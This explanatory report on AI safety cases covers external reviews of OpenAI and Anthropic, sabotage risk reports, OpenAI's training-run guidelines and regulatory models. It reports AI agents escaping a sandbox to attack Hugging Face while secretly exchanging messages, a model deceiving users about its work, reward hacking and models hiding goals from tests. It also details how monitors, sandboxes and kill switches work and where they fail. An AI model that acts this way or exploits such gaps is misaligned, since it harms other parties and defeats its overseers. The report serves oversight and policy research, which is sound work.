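Another excerpt, republished in Argentina as METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, lists what was out of scope: earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR took no payment.

Readers discussed these limits in comments on the LessWrong forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. They noted that the investigators couldn't query the model most responsible for the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers didn't have access to it either. OpenAI had planned for two days of work but invited the team back twice. It also covered the cost of running AI models for the analysis, which would have been about $400,000 at normal prices.

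The investigators needed those models because there was too much material for three people to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Using another company's model would at least have avoided relying on a model involved in the attack to help assess it.

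The second piece of work tested how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

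OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose on their own what OpenAI removed from it. Unlike the Hugging Face report, the summary doesn't show readers where OpenAI made an important cut.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

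Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why this matters. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. By then the company may already have used it internally, where some of the worst dangers arise. Such tests also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, and the model may recognise them as tests. Apollo thinks such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In June, METR made the related point about GPT-5.6 Sol that outsiders need deep access to the company's systems to tell whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors.

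OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a further test of the company's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

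Apollo's task is the closest to reviewing a safety case. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
- Demanding tests do not lead models to attempt it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

A developer could use these claims in a trustworthiness argument. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the new terms. The table compares these with the summer's terms.

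| Work | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days | One week of events; no use of the main model | 91-page report that notes important cuts |
| Monitoring test | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some staff; escorted, on OpenAI's devices | Broad summary; cuts not disclosed independently |
| Apollo | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, which can explain how cuts affected the conclusions |
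| Transluce | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from December | A few models and selected tests, plus safety case documents | One report, with no results about internal-only models |

The newer terms give reviewers more time, and more freedom to describe what they couldn't do. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

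These terms still fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may keep an employee who thinks managers have hidden a problem from speaking up.

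OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. OpenAI also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

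Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but he concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. Mother Jones goes further and argues that the assessments aren't truly independent, because OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate. That seems too strong for Transluce, because it has editorial control of its report and will give an uncut version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company can reasonably screen people who will see its secrets, but it is much harder to justify letting the company choose which employees they can speak to.

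The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because a safety case for internal use may concern exactly those models. The public would then have to trust that the committee acted on what it read. Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and the committee with disputes about access or cuts, but under its published terms it can't reject a safety case or delay a release.

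### Signs that a review has failed

If a red team has never rejected a draft, something is probably wrong, because first drafts should be expected to have serious flaws when the methods are this new. A case with no recorded defeaters is suspicious for the same reason. A company could submit a deliberately weak draft to get a rejection on record, so it helps to check what changed between versions.

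A review has also failed if its conclusion depends on evidence the reviewer couldn't check. For example, a safety case that cited OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring would rely on the company's word until someone tested the repairs. The reviewer should mark such evidence as unverified and say whether the conclusion would hold without it. A narrow scope can hide the same problem, since an investigation of one week can't show that nothing went wrong in the weeks before. A review that finishes after the release can't inform the decision to release.

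A company can test its reviewers by planting errors in a draft. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them along with twelve real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the draft contained about twenty real errors, and about eight of them remain. If the reviewers find none of the planted errors, the company should not rely on their approval.

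## Using safety cases in company decisions

Even a careful review of a safety case changes nothing if the company would release the model regardless of the findings. Companies have promised to let safety arguments constrain their decisions, and some have written such arguments, but examples of decisions that changed as a result are harder to find.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised

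In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI explains. By 2025 the policy also required an "affirmative case" for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. This was close to a safety case, and because of the pledge, Anthropic would have to pause if it couldn't make the argument.

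Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge in February 2026, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on risk reports instead, and covers how to choose outside reviewers, what access to give them and what to redact. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it hopes will act as a "forcing function" on its departments. By April it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals may be useful, but they are targets for the company's work, not conditions a model has to meet.

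The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Safety cases lose practical effect because a bad report has no automatic consequences, and Anthropic's leaders can read it and carry on. But the reports may become more honest, because report authors have a strong reason to avoid an alarming conclusion when they know it would halt the company.

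Anthropic has since given outsiders slightly more power over its risk reports. In April 2026, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request external reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now get a second opinion that managers didn't ask for, although this is a much weaker power than being able to stop a release.

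Google DeepMind still uses the term "safety case". Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can have a general release only after a governance body approves a safety case for it. If the company can't reduce the risk enough, it may pause deployment or further development, but it doesn't promise to. The first version of the framework, from 2024, presented the safeguards as steps Google would take first in the hope that others would follow, while the 2025 version presented them as recommendations for the whole industry.

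The best public example of Google DeepMind's reasoning is its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme. That conclusion was reassuring, so it gave the company no reason to change its plans. A safety case that the governance body had rejected would be better evidence that the promise affects the company's decisions.

### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model might take on its own, such as tampering with safety research. The report was practice for obligations Anthropic might face later. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Opus 4 had been in use since May, so the report came too late to inform the decision to release that model.

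Anthropic's top-level claim was that sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the longer version, in which Anthropic denied any "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic was moderately confident in each of its two main reasons: Opus 4 had no coherent dangerous goals (a trustworthiness argument), and it couldn't carry out complex sabotage without being caught (an inability argument). Anthropic also considered several ways that sabotage might lead to catastrophe and judged the risk from each to be low.

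The report contains something under each of the four headings that Buhl and colleagues use for a safety case:

| Part | What Anthropic supplied | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opus 4 and 4.1, used inside and outside the company, and future models within stated limits | Evidence about these models may not hold for later ones |
| Objective | Risk is "very low but not negligible" | No statement of how low is low enough |
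| Arguments | No coherent dangerous goals; too weak for complex, hidden sabotage; low risk on each route to catastrophe | One deception could defeat several arguments at once |
| Evidence | Test results and internal information, partly redacted for the public | Reviewers had to take some of it on trust |

The largest gap is in the objective, which is vague. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and "significant" appears twice in the claim without a definition. Anthropic's 2024 sketches had described the ideal conclusion of a safety case as a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but the report gave no such limit.

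The two main arguments also support each other less than they seem to. If "moderately confident" means 80%, each argument has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the doubts are independent, there is a 4% chance that the model has dangerous goals and is also capable enough to act on them unnoticed. But both errors could have the same cause, because a model that recognised its tests could have hidden both its goals and its abilities. In the worst case, the chance that both arguments fail is 20%. Neither figure is very low when the outcome might be a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the analysis of each route, and on how much damage such a model could do if it tried.

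METR, which had access to both the redacted and unredacted drafts, endorsed the conclusion, as did Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. METR warned that methods like those in the report seem insufficient for models that can subvert tests or safeguards. It had also assumed that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith, and it said the review process would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it. METR's endorsement is therefore good evidence that the argument followed from what Anthropic disclosed, but weaker evidence that Anthropic disclosed everything important.

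### The later reports

In its next sabotage report, which covered Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version, and promised a new review if the update included anything that materially changed its opinion.

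Publishing METR's reviews of both versions lets anyone compare them and see what changed, whereas with private review, readers see only the draft that passed. Customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks by then, though, so the review could improve the report but not affect the release.

Later in the spring, METR examined a different argument, from the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automating AI research. The risk is that AI systems could speed up their own development faster than people can manage. Anthropic cited a survey as evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned this evidence because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

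METR also criticized the structure of the argument. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. If AI tools doubled the pace of research, for example, a year's progress would take six months. Staff would have half as long to prepare safeguards for each new model, even if the company still needed every one of its researchers. Even strong evidence that the model can't replace those researchers doesn't address this danger.

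The February report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. This scope was clearer than the pilot's, which extended to future systems, but it went out of date quickly. One of METR's reviews considered the report as it stood on 27 April. METR noted that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had while the review was under way.

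One advantage of risk reports over safety cases is that they can simply state a problem. In August 2026, Anthropic used a risk report to disclose that its weapons classifiers had not been running on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. In a safety case, that discovery would have undermined the claim that the safeguards were in place, and Anthropic would have had to repair or withdraw the argument.

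### What OpenAI assumed before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their containment environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. The agents had also been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

The attack showed that developers cannot assume a sandbox, a closed computing environment with restricted access to everything else, will contain a highly capable model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now says the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. Because a sandbox may fail, a safety case for a training run also needs evidence about the model's goals and how well it is monitored, which the developer could leave out if nothing could escape the sandbox.

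OpenAI's first response included pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause was also prompted by early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI separately stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each job before letting it resume.

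The company also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's treatment of its largest planned reinforcement learning run came closest to the logic of a safety case. It held the run back while it did smaller-scale training and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. But OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. An outside reader would want to know what evidence it had gathered by then, and how much evidence it had decided in advance to require.

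### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to make the post's guidelines standard practice.

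The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to using a model inside the company or releasing it. This scope is narrow but a sensible place to start, because the Hugging Face attack happened long before any release and most earlier safety cases began with a finished model.

The first of the three parts of the technical guidelines covers alignment. Developers should check training data with AI agents and by hand, and adjust the graders (the systems that score a model's work) to penalise reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly. They should also track how often the model recognises tests, and set levels that would block the run. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, because training could otherwise teach the model to hide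 it.

The second part is containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the models that the sandboxes will hold. This tests the sandboxes against the kind of model they must contain, but it also gives a capable model a reason to break out, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first. Every service the model might reach during training needs similar testing.

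The third part is monitoring, which should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, so that investigators can rely on them.

According to the newsletter thezvi, a run would need approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff would record dissenting views in "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. After an incident, the company would look for the root cause and publish its findings.

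The newsletter praises the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. It also recommends that the board have a veto and that OpenAI count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it. Counting prevented attempts would matter a great deal in practice. If a model tries to escape ten times and the sandbox stops it each time, a log of successful escapes will be empty even though the evidence that the model is aligned has become much weaker.

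It seems right to doubt that the list makes a safety case. A company could do everything on it and still be unable to say how likely a catastrophe is, because the list doesn't explain why following these practices would make the run safe enough. The guidelines are most useful for specifying the evidence, but someone still has to write the argument that connects that evidence to a conclusion.

### What OpenAI says is now in place

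By 18 November 2026, OpenAI was saying that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Two days earlier, it had described its new outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Seven weeks is a short time to turn an aspiration into a working process, and a safety case that nobody outside the company has seen might be anything from a checklist to a full argument.

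The November post also describes how OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be sure that the model is aligned. Alignment and controls on the wider system matter more once staff or customers give the model access to real accounts and data.

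These stages are a good basis for a sequence of linked safety cases, since each has its own setting and main argument. The reasoning is most fragile when a model moves from research to internal use. The developer loosens containment at that point because it has become more confident in the model's alignment, but much of that confidence comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

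OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It runs each job in a restricted sandbox on a virtual machine, within a cluster that is also cut off from the internet, and has its strongest models continually try to get out. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch.

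Most of the delay may come before the 35 seconds begin. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were then expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full time, an agent could act for an hour before anyone gave the order to pause. A safety case that cited the 35 seconds would also have to show that the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage during that hour. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would remove most of the delay if it triggers reliably.

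### What led to the pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's November post mentions pausing training, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and introducing safety cases within a few sentences of each other. A reader might conclude that safety cases caused the other two, but the available accounts point to other causes:

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack and early test results for Astra |
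| Hold on the largest planned run, August | Too little evidence of alignment |
| Eleven-day halt to training and evaluation, September | An agent in training gained limited internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, September | Poor results on alignment tests |

The September halt in training began after an incident on the 20th, a week before OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases. Training must have resumed around the start of October, when OpenAI was still writing its framework for safety cases. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have used one to decide when it was safe to resume, though someone presumably had to argue that the gap was closed.

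The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at asking permission before continuing with a task. It sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done, and at times used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it, but hoped to use the same base model for further training. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model.

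Both decisions were based on evidence that something was wrong, and neither required a structured argument. The release decision was relatively easy because the model had got worse and an adequate predecessor was already on sale. It would be harder if the new model were much more capable than the last one and only slightly more deceptive. The company would then have to decide how much deception is too much, and a safety case should set that limit before the results arrive.

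### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a control researcher, has argued that writing safety cases harms people's thinking, and this is a strong concern inside a company. The people writing a safety case decide which tests to run, which odd results to follow up and which to explain away. If their task is to argue that the model is safe, the bias that Nancy Leveson described can affect hundreds of these small decisions. The finished document then reassures executives who have less time and knowledge than the writers. On this view, a safety case can leave a company worse informed than a plain list of test results would.

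Greenblatt's second objection is that companies in a race won't produce safety cases that give high assurance. For very capable models, this would require security that could keep out the best-resourced governments and a convincing way to limit the harm from a scheming model. He thinks companies are unlikely to achieve either within about four years. He also doubts that a company would slow down alone if its safety case failed, because its rivals would continue.

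If Greenblatt is right, much of the research on safety cases has little practical value. Researchers would be designing tests that could support a release if the results were good but would change nothing if they were bad. He would rather they looked for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, and that companies published risk reports. He thinks safety cases have only a small effect on company behaviour, especially at the less responsible companies. Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research, similarly complains that safety researchers focus too much on situations where there is enough political will to adopt costly measures.

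Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers should use a safety case to gather evidence throughout development, but the team's employer would still want to hear that the system is safe.

Joshua Clymer, who was lead author on the 2024 framework for justifying the safety of AI systems, gives a better reply from his own experience. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, and says working on them taught him about risks he would otherwise have missed. For example, one copy of a model might, very rarely, become hostile to people and then pass the argument that persuaded it to all the other copies. Ordinary tests would probably never reveal this. While trying to rule it out, Clymer came to think that developers may need varied models that don't share the same faults.

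Clymer's experience shows that the exercise can uncover dangers. However, he was considering general arguments about AI systems, and no product launch depended on his answer. Greenblatt worries about people whose company is waiting for them to finish.

Clymer partly agrees with the second objection. He thinks companies could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but won't be able to do so for vastly superhuman systems for at least five years. Even then, he believes careful developers could become more than 90% confident by using each trusted system to check a slightly more capable successor. For now he prefers risk reports, because safety cases take more work to write and restrict companies more. Another expert in the discussion, who was anonymous, drew the opposite conclusion from the commercial pressure, arguing that because developers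 want to release systems that may be unsafe, they should have to explain why they think the systems are safe enough.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that the first steps of safety engineering, when applied to a highly capable AI, immediately raise the unsolved scientific questions that agent foundations researchers study when they try to understand goal-directed systems in general. Long is a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, where Feakins and colleagues also work. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If it is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate.

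The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to define a system's boundary. A reasonable engineer might have drawn the boundary of a test run at the edge of the sandbox, which would have excluded another company's servers from both the system and its intended setting. The agents reached those servers anyway. But a boundary that covered everything an agent might reach would include much of the internet.

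### How the objections compare with events

Some evidence supports Greenblatt. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and it published its first sabotage reports after customers already had the models. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and said that it sprints from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems that keep human errors from becoming disasters. If the person responsible for those reports felt short of time, a longer and more demanding document could easily become a formality.

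But bad results have changed what a company did, though Greenblatt's second objection makes that seem unlikely. OpenAI stopped training twice and gave up a planned release. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in making that disadvantage sound large, and the pauses lasted days or weeks. They also followed serious incidents, one of which had harmed another company. The pauses show that a leading developer will accept a short delay when something has clearly gone wrong, but not that it would accept a long one because it couldn't prove that everything was right, which only a safety case would require.

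The evidence on biased thinking is mixed. Anthropic's sabotage reports reached reassuring conclusions, as Greenblatt would predict, but METR endorsed the first report after seeing the unredacted version. The missing argument about faster research is more worrying. METR, an outside reviewer, noticed the omission, while Anthropic had concentrated on whether full automation was close. This might be an ordinary oversight, and one example can't settle the matter, but people make this kind of mistake when they start from the claim they hope to defend.

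Companies could reduce both problems by deciding in advance which results would stop them. For example, before testing a new model, OpenAI could write down that it will not release any model that deceives users more often than the current one does, and name the people who would have to approve an exception. The test results would then determine whether OpenAI needed an exception to release the model. OpenAI's proposed blocking levels for evaluation awareness work this way. Such a rule takes a page to write, so a company can adopt it long before anyone knows how to write a complete safety case.

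A company can still change its own rule when a rival gets ahead. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, therefore proposes shared standards that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models. A developer would have to make something like a safety case to pass, and a more careful company would no longer lose ground by waiting until it could make one.

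## Using safety cases in regulation

A company that holds back a model because its safety case is weak may lose customers to a rival that doesn't write safety cases. A government can prevent this by setting the same requirements for every developer. It then has to decide what role safety cases should play, and whether its staff can tell good ones from bad ones.

### Four roles for a safety case

The least demanding use of safety cases in regulation is to share information. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could send the government a safety case with each release. Officials would have no power to punish a bad one, but they would see what the most careful developers do and could practise reviewing cases before anything depended on their judgement. The US has moved partly in this direction. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that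 an executive order in June 2026 sought voluntary access to the most advanced models before release. Officials with access can test a model, but they also need the developer's reasoning to understand why it thinks the model is safe.

A government could also grant permission only if it accepts the safety case, as regulators of nuclear plants and railways do. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. A safety case could give such an agency grounds for its decisions.

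In the third role, the law requires developers to manage risk but lets them choose how, and the safety case shows whether they have done enough. A regulator could ask for the safety case before or after release.

After an accident, a court could use a safety case to decide whether the developer had been negligent. The safety case would show which dangers the developer knew about and why it accepted them. That gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep doubts out of the document, since a list of unresolved defeaters that helps reviewers would also help a plaintiff.

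A government could encourage candour by limiting how others may use what a developer admits in a safety case. Australia has not yet decided whether to set similar limits for companies' incident reports. It announced plans for mandatory frontier AI rules in November 2026, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't address such limits. A government review released the same day as the announcement recommended exploring protections for reporting.

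### Safety cases compared with fixed rules

Instead of asking for an argument, a regulator could specify which tests developers must run and which safeguards they must use. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches on points that include these:

| | Fixed rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Can go out of date and be hard to change | The developer uses whatever methods suit the model |
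| Consistency | Inspectors can apply them the same way each time | Results depend on the reviewer's judgement |
| Cost to the developer | Often lower, with more legal certainty | Often higher |
| Cost to the regulator | Mostly in writing and updating the rules | Mostly in reviewing each case |
| Gaming | Developers can use loopholes | A weak case may get past a reviewer |
| Capture by industry | Lobbyists can influence the writing of the rules | Reviewers can do favours, or come to rely on the industry's knowledge |

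Two incidents from 2026 show how rules and safety arguments can each fail. OpenAI could have obeyed a rule requiring a sandbox, and its agents would still have attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had published a detailed argument for its weapons classifiers, but readers couldn't tell from it that the classifiers weren't running on its contractors' platforms. A rule requiring developers to send weekly test requests through every platform would probably have exposed the gap within days.

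Buhl and colleagues conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour using safety cases to decide whether a release is too risky. Experts can't say which precise practices would make a model safe enough, and rules written now could soon be obsolete. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, are few in number, and have the resources to produce safety cases. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues were least sure of another condition, that the technology poses a high risk. That doubt is harder to maintain now that OpenAI has rated a model Critical for cybersecurity and its agents have attacked another company.

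The number of developers may not stay small. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in July 2026 that open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities within 18 months (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Rules that depend on reviewing a few well-funded companies would do little about a model that anyone can download and modify.

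A regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to spot a bad argument in a safety case. This weakens the argument that developers should choose the methods because they know far more than the regulator. Buhl and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that safety cases are more suitable as a test of compliance once basic best practices exist and the regulator has enough capacity. Neither condition seems to be met. OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration in September 2026.

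For now, the paper's stronger proposal is to combine fixed rules with safety cases. A regulator would set rules for well-understood risks and require safety cases for frontier models. As the frontier advanced, the regulator could turn the best practices from those cases into rules for later models of similar ability. Every developer would then have to send weekly test requests, while the developer of a model like Astra would also have to argue that its safeguards were sufficient.

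### How Britain regulates offshore installations

The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry, led by Lord Cullen, recommended that the operator or owner of every offshore installation write a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, for acceptance. HSE describes this as the inquiry's central recommendation. HSE and an environmental regulator now do this work together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

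*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* set out what each side must do. For the owner of a mobile drilling rig that has never worked in British waters, the main steps are:

1. An independent verifier examines the arrangements for equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one. The verifier can't examine anything for which they have been responsible.
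2. The owner writes the safety case and sends it to the regulator at least three months before moving the rig into place, unless the regulator allows less time. The owner also has to state that the list of critical equipment and the plan for maintaining it are suitable, after considering any reservations the verifier has raised.
3. The regulator assesses the case. The owner can't move the rig into place to start work until the regulator accepts it.
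4. Once the rig is working, the owner must follow the procedures in the case that affect safety or the environment. Breaking this duty can lead to prosecution.
5. The owner reviews the whole case at least every five years, and needs the regulator's acceptance before making a material change to it.

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) divides the assessment of a safety case among several roles. Specialists assess the topics they know, and an assessment manager combines their findings into a recommendation. A case manager approves the recommendation. A separate decision-maker checks that the assessment was adequate and decides whether to accept the case. HSE also publishes the principles that guide the assessment, so owners can see the standard before they start writing.

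A company should rarely be surprised when a regulator refuses its safety case. When the U.K. oil and gas regime was new, inspectors first checked that a case contained enough information to assess, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. They then assessed it in detail and, if they found a problem that might affect acceptance, sent the company an "issue note" as soon as possible.

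The regulator can also act after accepting a case. It can order the owner to revise the case, but must explain why and allow at least 28 days. If the revisions aren't good enough, it can suspend the case, and the rig must stop operating until the suspension ends. The regulator can also prohibit operation if it thinks the measures against major accidents don't meet legal requirements.

Inspectors then sample whether companies do what their safety cases describe, as HSE's *Inspection* explains. AI companies' claims need the same kind of check. On 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An inspector who had asked for a demonstration of the switch might have found the fault beforehand.

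The greatest difference from current practice in AI is that a company regulated through safety cases can't weaken its promises on its own. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. A rig owner who wanted to drop an important safeguard would have to send the regulator a revised safety case and wait for an answer.

Some of the offshore regime would be hard to copy for AI. The regulations can define a major accident on a rig because the dangers, such as fire, explosion and loss of control of a well, are familiar. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. Suspending a rig's safety case also removes most of the danger, but suspending the safety case for a model with published weights would not.

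### What current laws require

None of the main frontier AI laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval of a safety case before releasing a model. The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Developers can voluntarily use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a model report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. The report therefore has a scope, an argument, evidence and an objective, but the objective depends on the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could apply different standards to equally dangerous models.

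California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents. The transparency report includes some of the evidence a safety case would contain, and the framework sets out the company's own thresholds. But the law doesn't require a full argument that a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

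New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, based on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and has the same gap. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits, which supply some of the outside review that a safety case needs. Their value depends on what the auditor has to assess. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company that followed a weak one. Timing is also a problem, because a company that releases a new model every two months would release six between audits.

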